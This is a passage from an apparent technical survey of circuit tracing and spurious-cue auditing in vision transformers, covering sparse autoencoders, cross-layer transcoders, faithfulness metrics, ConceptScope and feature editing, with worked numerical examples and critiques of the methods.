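The weight of the edge is the size of the drop. For the picture of a school bus, the features at one layer include "lights" and "trees", and those at a later layer include "flashing lights" and "school". Suppose, using invented numbers, that setting "lights" to zero lowers "flashing lights" from 3.0 to 1.2 but leaves "school" at 2.5. The circuit then has a strong edge from "lights" to "flashing lights" and none from "lights" to "school". Repeating this for every feature and every pair of neighbouring layers links colours such as "yellow" in the first layers to "bus" near the end. A strong path to the answer through "trees" would be a reason to suspect a spurious cue.

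This is real ablation, so it doesn't depend on gradients, but it requires many runs. With 300 features active somewhere in the image at each layer, tracing all 11 pairs of neighbouring layers in a ViT-B would take 3,300 runs of a single block, as much computation as 275 runs of the whole model.

The next block receives a reconstruction instead of the original activations, and this alone can lower some of its features. The drop should therefore be measured against a run that uses the full reconstruction, with no feature set to zero. Otherwise, a poor reconstruction would produce edges from every feature. Stevens and colleagues avoided this problem in their edits by adding the reconstruction error back.

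A plausible path isn't evidence that the circuit is right. "Lights" leading to "flashing lights" sounds convincing, but both names were matched automatically using CLIP and could be wrong. The abstract of *Inside the Visual Mind* reports figures for the vocabulary and the effect of editing, but not for the accuracy of the traced circuits. Related methods are a better source for tests of accuracy.

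### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one layer, but not how the model turns them into the next layer's activations. Features in different SAEs are connected through attention and an MLP, so the strength of each connection varies from image to image. Chen and colleagues argue that SAEs therefore can't provide a general view of the model unless someone averages the connections over a large dataset. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly rejects SAEs because they don't clearly expose causal relations between features.

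Both use transcoders instead. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts its output from a few active features. In the version for vision-language models, each transcoder replaces the MLP of one layer. Chen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which the features of one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers:

$$z^{l} = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

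- $x^l$ is the input to the MLP at layer $l$ for one token.
- $W_{\text{enc}}^l$ contains one row per feature, as in an SAE.
- $\phi$ is JumpReLU.
- $z^l$ is the list of feature activations at layer $l$.
- $W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}$ contains the directions that features at layer $l'$ write to layer $l$.
- $\hat{y}^l$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $l$.

For example, the CLT predicts the output of the third MLP from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. In a ViT with 12 layers, a feature in the first layer has 12 decoder directions and a feature in the last layer has one. One early "yellow" feature can therefore contribute to every later layer, whereas separate SAEs would need a "yellow" feature in each layer.

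The researchers trained all layers together on 250 million tokens from ImageNet, including CLS tokens, and aimed for about 35 active features. The training loss is the sum of all layers' prediction errors and a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off for strong activations, so it shrinks them less than an L1 penalty would. With 6,144 features per layer, a CLT for ViT-B has about 425 million weights, five times as many as the ViT.

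### Reading a global circuit from the weights

A CLT feature always writes the same directions, and a later feature always reads with the same encoder row. Chen and colleagues can therefore calculate how well the two fit together without running a single image:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l \in L_{st}} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\ W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum includes everything that feature $s$ writes to the layers between $s$ and $t$, and the brackets stand for the dot product with the direction that $t$ reads. A large positive weight means $s$ pushes the residual stream in a direction that activates $t$.

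However, two unrelated features can have a large weight by accident, because thousands of directions share 768 dimensions. The researchers therefore multiply the weight by the share of cases in which both features are active:

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = \Pr(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0) \cdot w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose "water" has a weight of 0.6 to "duck" and the two are active together in 2% of cases, while "piano keys" has a weight of 1.5 to "duck" but is active with it in only 0.01% of cases. After the correction, the edges have strengths of 0.012 and 0.00015, so the edge from "water" is 80 times as strong.

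The resulting global concept circuit is too large to read, so the researchers extract a smaller graph for each class. They start with the last-layer features that are most active on images of the class, add the features with the strongest edges to these, and continue backward through the layers until there are none left to add. For "dog", the graph might lead from "fur texture" to "four-legged animal" to "dog".

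Only the weights $w_{s \to t}$ are strictly input-invariant, although Chen and colleagues apply the term to the whole global circuit. The correction depends on the images used to count co-activations. If a "water" feature and a "waterbird" feature detected their concepts perfectly, they would be active together in 22% of the Waterbirds training images but only 11% of the test images. The edge between them would be twice as strong on the training set, even though the model is the same. A strong edge from a background feature can therefore partly reflect the dataset.

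The weights also leave out attention. They compare what one feature writes to a token with what another reads from the same token, so the formula has no term for information that moves from a patch of lake to the CLS token. For background cues, this movement may be the most important part. The researchers acknowledge that CLTs mainly capture the MLPs and reflect attention only indirectly.

### Does the global circuit contain the right features?

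Chen and colleagues tested the global circuit on 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, they set the ten upstream features with the strongest edges to their average values and measured the model's accuracy. They compared this with removing random features and with choosing features by only half of the formula, either the raw weights or the co-activations.

| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
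|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten in the global circuit | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Removing ten of the circuit's features cut CLIP's accuracy by almost two thirds. DINO's accuracy fell much less, so its circuit may miss more of what the model uses, or DINO may have more features that can replace the removed ones. The combined formula worked better than either half alone in all three models.

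Random features are a weak comparison because many are probably inactive on pictures of the class, and removing an inactive feature does little. Features chosen by co-activation are a fairer comparison because they are active on those pictures. The global circuit's advantage over them is 28 percentage points for CLIP, 18 for the supervised ViT and 10 for DINO. CLIP's accuracy rose by six points when the researchers removed random features, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

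The test shows that the circuit contains important features, but not that its edges are correct. If "water" matters for "duck", removing it will lower accuracy whether it acts through "lake scene", as the graph might show, or through some other path.

The researchers also added up the edges between layers to compare the three models. CLIP had strong connections among its deep layers, DINO among its shallow and middle layers, and the supervised ViT mostly between neighbouring layers. They link CLIP's pattern to its ability to generalise, and DINO's to its success at tasks such as labelling every pixel. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and three models are too few to test them.

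### A circuit for a single image

The global circuit describes general tendencies, while an auditor often wants to know why the model misclassified one particular picture. For this, Chen and colleagues run the picture through the model and calculate the attribution from each feature to each later one:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

They then add up the edges of the same feature over all tokens, and discard nodes that contribute little to the class score and edges that have little influence on the remaining nodes. For a picture of a school bus, the circuit from CLIP's ViT-B/32 starts with features such as "blue" and "grid", continues with "wheels" and "windows", and ends with "working vehicle" and "school bus".

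Two metrics measure how much of the model's behaviour such a circuit $C$ explains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(G \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the class score when every feature outside the circuit has its average value, $m(G)$ is the score with the full graph, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when all features have their average values. $G \setminus C$ is everything except the circuit. Suppose the full graph gives a school bus a score of 10 and the empty graph a score of 2. If the circuit alone gives 8, its faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. If the graph without the circuit gives 4, completeness is 2/8 = 0.25. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because it means little of the score remains without the circuit.

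Faithfulness and completeness can diverge when features have the same effect. A circuit that contains "water" but not "reeds" may be perfectly faithful, since "water" alone is enough to activate "lake scene". But its completeness would be poor, because removing the circuit would leave "reeds" in place and the score unchanged.

The researchers compared CLT circuits with circuits from SAEs that had the same dictionary size and sparsity. They again used 50 ImageNet classes and combined the circuits of all images in each class. CLTs did better on both faithfulness and completeness for all three models and at every circuit size. On CLIP, their average advantage was 24.4% for faithfulness and 22.1% for completeness.

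This is good evidence for CLTs over SAEs under the same procedure, but the procedure may put SAEs at a disadvantage. Gradients in ViTs are noisy, and another group found that correcting them makes SAE circuits much more faithful.

### The residual replacement model

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), that group trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. They annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, and checked one another's descriptions.

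Early features responded to patterns within single patches. One detected L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner lay inside one patch. Later features responded to object parts, such as the foreheads of various animals. In blind ratings by the researchers and 16 people from outside the field, SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in the early or late layers. Some seemed to represent the space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. A path from a colour to an object may therefore include features that people cannot identify.

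The residual replacement model connects the features of neighbouring layers into a graph. It skips the question of what each attention head or MLP does and estimates only how the features at one layer affect those at the next. The importance of an edge from $u$ to $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u')$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ and $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes. If "round shape" is 3 above its median, each unit of it adds 0.8 to "round fruit", and each unit of "round fruit" adds 0.5 to the score for "Granny Smith", then the edge has an importance of 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2.

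To extract a circuit, the researchers select the $k$ most important features in the last layer. They then select the $k$ features in the previous layer with the most important edges to those features, and repeat this step back to the first layer. Earlier methods chose features by their total effect on the output, so they could include features that act along paths outside the circuit.

The researchers tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. The table shows faithfulness in per cent, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

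| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features chosen by total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features chosen by edges | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features chosen by edges, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons chosen by edges, with corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Features gave much better circuits than neurons. Correcting the gradients made the largest difference for CLIP, raising faithfulness from 52.2% to 82.3%. That gain is larger than the advantage Chen and colleagues found for CLTs, although the different setups make the figures hard to compare. Comparing both kinds of circuit with corrected gradients would show how much of the CLTs' advantage remains.

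Completeness was less informative in this study. Removing the best circuits eliminated almost 100% of the class score, but removing random features eliminated 78–90%. The models apparently tolerate few such changes, so a good completeness score may depend little on which features were removed.

Neither metric tests the edges directly, so the researchers also ablated a circuit's features at one layer and measured how much the activations of its features at later layers fell. The average drop was about 54% for the best circuits and between 31% and 36% for random ones. The edges are therefore informative, but much of the effect would have occurred with features picked at random.

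For an image of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit with three features per layer has features for "green" from the first layers on, for round shapes from layer 6 (counting from 0), for round fruit by layer 8 and for Granny Smiths in layer 9. In another circuit, colour contrasts combine into lines and lines into curves, much as in InceptionV1.

Many important edges in such a graph connect features with very similar directions, which suggests that the residual stream is carrying the same information forward. If so, a chain of five "green" nodes shows only that the information persisted, without showing that the model computed anything new from it. Circuits small enough to read may also be less faithful than the table suggests, because its averages include larger circuits.

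### Can transcoders replace the original layers?

An explanation based on a transcoder describes the ViT only if the transcoder behaves like the MLPs it approximates. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested this independently of Chen's group. They trained CLTs on two CLIP models, replaced the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions and measured how well CLIP still classified images. The results below are for ViT-B/32 on 100 ImageNet classes, with 128 active features per token at each layer.

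| Layers replaced | CLS token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The CLT can replace the last five layers without loss, but replacing all layers for all tokens causes a loss of 11.5 percentage points. The predictions for single layers are fairly accurate, so the loss comes from errors that build up across layers. During training, the CLT always receives the ViT's real activations. Once it replaces the first MLP, however, the second layer receives a slightly wrong input and adds its own error.

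The loss of accuracy depends on the model and the type of CLT. On ViT-B/16, a JumpReLU CLT lowered accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1% when it replaced everything. A version that kept the features with the largest absolute values lowered it to 70.8%. Chen and colleagues also used JumpReLU, but with about 35 active features, and ran their school-bus example on ViT-B/32. Using fewer active features usually increases the error, so their CLT may be less accurate than these.

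The good results for the CLS token offer little reassurance about background cues, because all 49 patches still went through the original MLPs in that test, and the ViT first represents water in the patches. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure. When Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the source layer that contributed most to the last MLP's output, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on ImageNet but by only 0.3 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

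Ordinary transcoders, which predict each MLP's output only from features of the same layer, did about as well as cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in these tests. CLTs are still preferable because they make contributions across layers explicit. For patch tokens, most of an MLP's output came from features of the same layer, while the output for the CLS token depended on features from many earlier layers.

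One way to deal with the errors is to include them in the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* adds an error node, which contains the difference between the original MLP output and its predicted value. The residual replacement model does the same for its SAEs. The graph then accounts for everything the model computed on that image, but the error nodes have no labels. One appears alongside position features in a circuit for a feature that detects the left side of objects. If a watermark influences the prediction through an error node, the graph shows only that something unknown contributed.

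### Including attention heads

Żukowska and colleagues instead treat each attention head and each MLP as a node in the graph. Each edge is what one component adds to another's input through the residual stream. A ViT-B has about 2,000 edges when the graph is simplified so that all heads in a layer share one input.

Vi-CD uses pairs of pictures to find the edges that matter for a class. One is an ordinary photograph, such as a zebra on grass, and the other is the same photograph after an image model has painted over the zebra. Vi-CD goes through the edges one by one and replaces the value each carries with the value from the picture without the zebra. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes, Vi-CD leaves the edge out of the circuit.

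On ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges classified images of their class almost perfectly. Related classes had more similar circuits. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more edges than those for a corgi and a revolver. In CLIP, suppressing a circuit for misleading text cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

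However, the method hides background cues. Both pictures show the same grass, so replacing an edge that carries information about grass changes nothing, and the method removes that edge. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for objects. But the removed edges still carry information about the grass during the test, and the small circuit may succeed partly because of that information. To find a background circuit, one could use pairs that change the grass and keep the zebra.

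The accuracy figures come from images of the circuit's own class. A circuit that favored "zebra" for every image would also score well, so the figures don't show that a zebra circuit can distinguish zebras from horses.

When the researchers repeated the search with different images of the same class, the overlap between circuits was 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each share between 75 and 89. The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy in the model, where several paths can do the same job, and suggest that there is a range of possible circuits instead of a single correct one. Someone who finds no path from a watermark to the answer in one circuit should therefore repeat the search before ruling out such a path.

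Vi-CD has to test every edge at least once, so it is slower than gradient-based methods. Its nodes also have no names, since a head can respond to many unrelated things. Most nodes in feature circuits do have names, but these circuits don't directly explain attention. Żukowska and colleagues propose combining the two approaches.

### What is lost when patches are added up?

A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so a graph with a separate node for each feature on each token would be impossible to read. Chen and colleagues therefore sum the edges over tokens, and the residual replacement model averages the activations. Combining tokens works well for "green" on an apple, where neighbouring patches contain much the same information.

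Position can be essential for identifying a spurious cue. A "blue" node with a strong edge to "waterbird" could represent blue feathers or a blue lake, and the summed graph can't distinguish them. Summing can also cancel effects. If "blue" adds 2 to the "waterbird" score on the lake and subtracts 2 on the feathers, the sum is zero and the edge disappears, even though the lake pushed the model toward "waterbird".

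The CLS token is part of the same sum or average, so the graph doesn't show which patches it took its information from. The residual replacement model paper leaves this question for future work. A compromise would be to divide the image with a mask and keep two nodes per feature, one for the bird and one for the background. The graph would be twice as large but could show whether the influence came from the bird's patches or the background's, though not where the information started.

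## Can the decomposition reveal spurious cues that nobody has labelled?

A concept circuit can confirm that a classifier uses water to recognise waterbirds, but only if someone thinks of checking the water. To find a cue that nobody has thought of, an audit has to search thousands of features and pick out the suspicious ones. It then has to show three things about each of them:

- **The feature stands for the cue.** A feature named "water" has to respond to water, and not to waterbirds or to anything blue.
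- **The model uses the feature.** Changing the feature has to change the prediction.
- **The cue isn't part of the class.** Water doesn't define a waterbird, but webbed feet help to.

Image pairs that differ only in the cue can test whether a feature represents it, and ablating the feature can test whether the model uses that feature. Measuring the model can't show that the cue isn't part of the class, because that depends on what the class means and where someone intends to use the model. A person has to decide this or choose a substitute for the decision.

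### Comparing right and wrong predictions

The model's mistakes are one place to look for unknown cues. *Inside the Visual Mind* analyses 1,900 failure images from 38 classes by comparing the SAE features behind right and wrong predictions. For canoes that the model labelled "paddle", the differences include "holding", "people", "mountain", "water" and "shade". For parallel bars that it labelled "high bar", they include "gymnast", "flying", "bar", "downward" and "indoor".

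The analysis sorts the failures into seven modes: part-whole confusion, missing key concept, spurious co-occurrence, misleading motion, age bias, background shortcut and colour bias. Their shares range from 5.3% to 23.7%. Each share matches a whole number of classes out of 38, so the analysis probably gave each class a single mode. If so, all "canoe" failures count as one kind, even if the water caused the errors in some pictures and the people caused them in others.

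The lists are useful because nobody had to suggest "mountain" in advance, but they don't determine the failure mode. In the canoe list, the water and the mountain could indicate a background shortcut, or the people holding something could indicate a spurious co-occurrence. Some pictures may also show a paddle more prominently than the canoe, in which case "paddle" is hardly a mistake.

With so many features, some will also appear to matter by chance. If none of 6,144 features mattered, testing each at the usual 5% significance level would still show about 307 that appear to differ between right and wrong predictions. A stronger test would be to change the listed features and check whether the wrong predictions become right.

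Mistakes also reveal a cue only if some images break the usual pairing of cue and label. The imaginary classifier that uses only the background gets 240 Waterbirds training images wrong, and comparing these with the others would reveal that it relies on the background. Without those 240 images, it would make no mistakes, so there would be nothing to compare. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) raises this objection to methods that look for bias in a model's failures.

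### Flagging cues from the model's weights

Chen and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't need any mistakes. It looks for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely appear with it. The procedure for each class is as follows:

1. Find the target concept, which is the feature with the most influence on the class score.
2. Collect images of the class from ImageNet and two other annotated datasets, LVIS and Visual Genome, to reduce the effect of any one dataset's bias.
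3. Count how often each other feature is active in the same image as the target concept.
4. Compare these counts with the strength of each feature's edge to the target concept in the global concept circuit.

| | Often active with the target | Rarely active with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Strong edge | Causal | Spurious |
| Weak edge | Non-discriminative | Not flagged |

In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues had found both cues in a ResNet-50 by inspecting images. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different models and different ways of finding features.

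Chen and colleagues believe theirs is the first work that aims to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. Their method selects features automatically, but they acknowledge that interpreting the concepts requires human inspection. For example, someone has to look at a flagged feature's images to learn that it responds to graffiti.

### Would this rule flag the water?

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water. If a model relied heavily on the water, its "water" feature would have a strong edge and would nearly always be active with the target concept, so the rule would classify the feature as causal. The following made-up example assumes that the reference images have the same proportions and that all three features have strong edges to "waterbird".

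| Feature | Share of waterbird images in which it is active | Category under the rule | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | 95% | Causal | Spurious |
| "Webbed foot" | 20% | Spurious | Part of the class |
| "Buoy" | 3% | Spurious | Spurious |

The rule finds the buoy but gets the other two wrong, because water is usually visible while a bird's feet are often hidden. Reference images from other datasets help only if the object and the cue appear together less often in them. Choi and Lim estimate that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. If people mostly photograph these turtles on beaches, adding more photographs won't make sand rare enough for the rule to flag it.

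The edge strengths cause a second problem, because they already include co-activation. One can write an edge's strength as two probabilities times the raw weight:

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = \Pr(a_t > 0) \cdot \Pr(a_s > 0 \mid a_t > 0) \cdot w_{s \to t}$$

The first factor is the same for every feature connected to target $t$. The second is close to the count in step 3, although that count uses different images and is made over whole images. So a feature active in 10% of the target's images needs a raw weight nine times as large as one active in 90% to get an edge of the same strength. The rule is therefore likely to miss rare cues unless their raw weights are very large.

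Using the raw weights instead would create false alarms, such as flagging "piano keys" as a spurious cue for "duck" in the earlier example.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with two classes, which isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. They don't report how many of the 322 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found the rule would recover, or how many harmless features it would flag. They also don't give cut-offs for a "high" weight or "low" co-activation, and even whether the rule flags graffiti depends on the cut-off. Choi and Lim list graffiti among the more commonly active concepts in ImageNet's freight-car images, but it may be common only compared with concepts like rusty chains, and still rarer than the train itself.

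### Auditing the dataset

Choi and Lim's method, ConceptScope, uses an SAE to look for correlations in a dataset, and can do so before anyone has trained a classifier on it. They trained the SAE on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and kept 3,103 of its 32,768 features, discarding any that were never strongly active or were active in too many images. GPT-4o named the remaining features for about $7, but ConceptScope doesn't use these names to sort the features.

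For each class, ConceptScope takes the 20 features with the highest average activation and separates "target" concepts, which are essential for recognising the class, from "context" concepts. It masks the regions of an image where a feature is active, then does the opposite and keeps only those regions. If $s$ is CLIP's similarity between an image and the class name, $x$ is the original image, $x_{-c}$ is the image without the regions for concept $c$, and $x_c$ contains only those regions, then

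$$\text{necessity} = \frac{s(x)}{s(x_{-c})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{s(x_c)}{s(x)}$$

ConceptScope averages the necessity and sufficiency ratios over images of the class, then takes the mean of the two averages as an alignment score. In one freight-car example, the similarity was 0.25 for the original image, 0.20 without the train and 0.27 with only the train. Necessity is then 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, sufficiency is 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, and the score is about 1.17. Masking the graffiti or the rails hardly changed the similarity, and keeping only those regions lowered it.

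Concepts with high scores for their class count as target concepts, and the rest count as context. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. The researchers found an average of 2.45 biases per class. These included mannequins for "necklace", East Asian cultural settings for "bridegroom" and New York City for "ice skating rink".

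The ConceptScope paper tested its method on known biases by taking the bias concepts of one class and retrieving the ten test images from another class that activated them most. On Waterbirds, all ten had the expected background. Two earlier methods also scored 100%, and random images would have scored 50% because the test set is balanced. On the version of NICO++ with the strongest correlations between classes and contexts, ConceptScope scored 74.0%, compared with 65.0% for the best earlier method.

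This test mainly measures whether the features represent the cues. It doesn't count false alarms, which could be common because ConceptScope compares concepts within a class, not between classes. For example, "sky" might be one of the strongest context concepts for both kites and aeroplanes, in which case it wouldn't help a model tell them apart.

The filter also makes small cues easy to miss. A feature stays in the dictionary only if its activation, averaged over all 257 tokens, exceeds 0.5 in at least one image. A feature for a lake that covers half the picture needs an activation of only about 1 on each patch it covers, while a feature for a watermark that covers two patches needs about 64 on each.

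ConceptScope provides only indirect evidence that models use the biases it finds. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's validation images into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average for the class, and tested 34 models on them. Accuracy tended to be highest when both concepts were strong and lower when only the target was strong. This is consistent with the models relying on the bias concepts, but images without the usual surroundings may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual camera angle.

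### Can CLIP decide what belongs to the class?

ConceptScope uses CLIP to decide what belongs to a class, which is risky because CLIP may rely on the same spurious cues. If CLIP had learned to associate feeders with hummingbirds, it would still rate an image with only a feeder as similar to the word "hummingbird". The feeder would get a high sufficiency score and could count as a target concept. ConceptScope could therefore miss the cues that CLIP relies on most.

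Choi and Lim tested this risk by pasting 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP favoured the ocean, with an average similarity to "albatross" of 0.281 there and 0.252 in the forest. However, "ocean" and "forest" had alignment scores between 0.83 and 0.88 on both backgrounds, while "seabird" scored 1.05 and 1.15, so ConceptScope correctly treated the ocean as context.

This result is reassuring for the albatross, but it covers only one class, and the background had a fairly small effect. The researchers also repeated the sorting with three versions of CLIP trained on different data and found an average agreement of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The high agreement shows that the results are stable, but all three versions learned from captioned images and could share the same mistakes.

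### A feature on the background may not represent the background

ConceptScope's masks also assume that a feature represents whatever is in the regions where it is active. The "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 violate this assumption, because they are active on the background but depend on the object.

Suppose CLIP has such a feature for rabbits. In a picture of a rabbit in a meadow, the feature would be active on the grass. Masking the grass would hardly change the similarity to "rabbit", because the rabbit would still be visible, while keeping only the grass would lower the similarity. ConceptScope would therefore classify the feature as context. Since the feature is active in most rabbit pictures, it could count as a bias. A language model shown only the unmasked regions would probably name it "grass". The audit would report a correlation with grass even if the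 rabbits were in many different places.

*Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2025) explains why late layers are prone to this kind of error. Their features combine information from the entire image, so selecting patches at those layers doesn't limit the model to what the patches show. The paper proposes a model that selects regions of the image, then classifies the image using only those regions. Fel and colleagues' test, which masks the object, would show that "grass" is the wrong name for the rabbit feature.

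### CLIP, medical images and social bias

*From What to How* audits CLIP itself by estimating how much each SAE feature contributes to the output and comparing this with a description of the images that activate the feature. A feature is suspicious if it is influential but its meaning is unexpected for the class. The audit therefore depends on what the auditor expects. Someone who expects reeds in a picture of a waterbird wouldn't flag an influential "reeds" feature, even if it is a spurious cue.

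*VisualScratchpad* leaves more of the search to the user. Its interactive display uses attention from text to image to link visual features with the words that a vision-language model processes. These links can suggest which features influenced an answer, but strong attention alone doesn't prove that a feature did.

For medical images, Choi and Lim recommend training the SAE on images from the relevant field. They cite CytoSAE, developed for blood cells, and Mammo-SAE as evidence that SAEs can work there. This doesn't show that an audit would find an unknown cue in a medical classifier. Meissen and colleagues' "blurred tissue" feature comes closer to showing this, because nobody had labelled the blur beforehand, but they didn't show that a diagnosis depended on it.

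The evidence on social bias is also limited. ConceptScope scored 100% on CelebA, but researchers already knew about the gender cue there. Choi and Lim describe two earlier methods that also examined gender. LaViSE, which interprets individual neurons, was used to study gender bias in COCO, and SpLiCE was used to compare the "woman" and "man" classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. Neither method uses an SAE, and Choi and Lim object that someone has to specify in advance what counts as bias.

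The "bridegroom" result is closer to a discovery, because nobody had chosen culture as the category to test. But it concerns ImageNet's photographs. To show that a particular model is biased, an auditor would have to test whether it recognises bridegrooms less reliably in other cultural settings.

### Detecting shortcuts without an SAE

An audit can look for unlabelled cues without an SAE. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) developed a method that detects shortcuts and reduces their effect. They report that it significantly improved worst-group and average accuracy on several datasets with little human annotation. Human experts found the detected shortcuts meaningful, and the method can run on consumer hardware.

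One of the tests used ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, some of which show coloured bandages next to the lesion. To measure worst-group accuracy, Kuhn and colleagues cut bandages out of unused training images and pasted them onto images of malignant tumours, varying their size, colour and position to match the training data. A classifier that treats a bandage as a sign of a harmless lesion would miss these tumours, so the edited images test whether the model uses the cue.

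The studies differ in what they require and in how they connect a cue to the model's behaviour.

| Study | Main requirements | What it looks for | Evidence that a model uses the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inside the Visual Mind* | Class labels and images the model gets wrong | Features that differ between right and wrong predictions | Association with mistakes |
| Chen and colleagues | A CLT and images of the class from several datasets | Strong edges between features that are rarely active together | Edge strength |
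| Choi and Lim | Class labels, an SAE and CLIP | Common context concepts in a dataset | Accuracy of 34 models on four groups of images |
| *From What to How* | An SAE and descriptions of its features | Influential features with an unexpected meaning | Attribution |
| Kuhn and colleagues | A transformer and little annotation | Shortcuts, without an SAE | Higher worst-group accuracy after correction |

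The results don't show which approach finds the most cues, because the studies used different models, datasets and measures. Kuhn and colleagues have relatively direct evidence that the model used a cue, since reducing the cue's effect should help the worst group only if the model relied on it.

### What would a fair benchmark contain?

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders (2024)* points out that many datasets contain shortcuts, but that this alone isn't enough to assess a detection method. If an audit of ImageNet flags 500 features, nobody knows how many of them are spurious cues or how many cues the audit missed.

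A fair benchmark would therefore use training images with planted cues and hide the list of cues from the people running the audit. The cues should include large backgrounds, small marks and changes in texture, because methods that average over patches favour the backgrounds. Some should appear in nearly every image of a class and others in only a few percent, since Chen and colleagues' rule is likely to work poorly at both extremes.

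Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. The benchmark's designers would have to add and remove the cue in test images to check whether the predictions change. Cues that the model represents but doesn't use would serve as decoys. A second model, trained on the same images with the cues assigned at random, would provide another check, because any planted cue that an audit flags in that model is a false alarm.

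Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because a dictionary contains so many harmless features. Suppose a dictionary has 6,144 features, ten of which represent planted cues that the model uses. An audit that flags 90% of these and 2% of the others would find nine of the cues along with about 123 false alarms, so only about 7% of the flagged features would represent planted cues. At 15 seconds per feature, a person could look through the flagged features in about 33 minutes, although deciding whether each cue is part of the class might take much longer.

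Misses are harder to correct, because the person never sees them. Suppose the SAE has a feature for 45% of the cues, the audit detects the influence of 80% of those, and the person correctly judges that 90% of the detected cues are not part of the class. The audit finds 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 32% of the cues. Counting the misses at each step would show whether to improve the SAE, the measure of influence or the decision about the class.

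## Does editing concepts stop a model from using a spurious cue?

If an audit finds that a "water" feature influences the answer "waterbird", the obvious next step is to switch that feature off. This is a form of steering, which means changing the output by editing feature activations while the model's weights stay fixed. At a given layer, it works as follows:

1. Encode each token's activation $x$ with the SAE to get the feature activations $f$.
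2. Give the features in a chosen set $S$ new values $\tilde f_k$ and leave the others alone.
3. Decode the result.
4. Add back the reconstruction error $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$.
5. Run the remaining layers on the edited activation $\tilde x$.

$$\tilde x = W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde f + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon = x + \sum_{k \in S} (\tilde f_k - f_k)\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$. The second form shows that the edit moves the activation only along the directions of the chosen features. In the earlier example with two neurons, suppose the activation is (1.6, −0.8), and "webbed foot" has strength 2 and "open water" has strength 1. Setting "open water" to zero subtracts its direction, (−0.5, −0.87), and leaves (2.1, 0.07).

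Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back preserves everything the SAE did not capture. If that includes part of the cue, the model can still use that part after the edit.

Stevens and colleagues' edits to feathers and sand worked this way. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) points out that such edits don't require retraining the ViT or the parts that perform the tasks. An edit is also easy to undo, and a researcher can apply it to one task and not another.

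### Removing the trees and rocks

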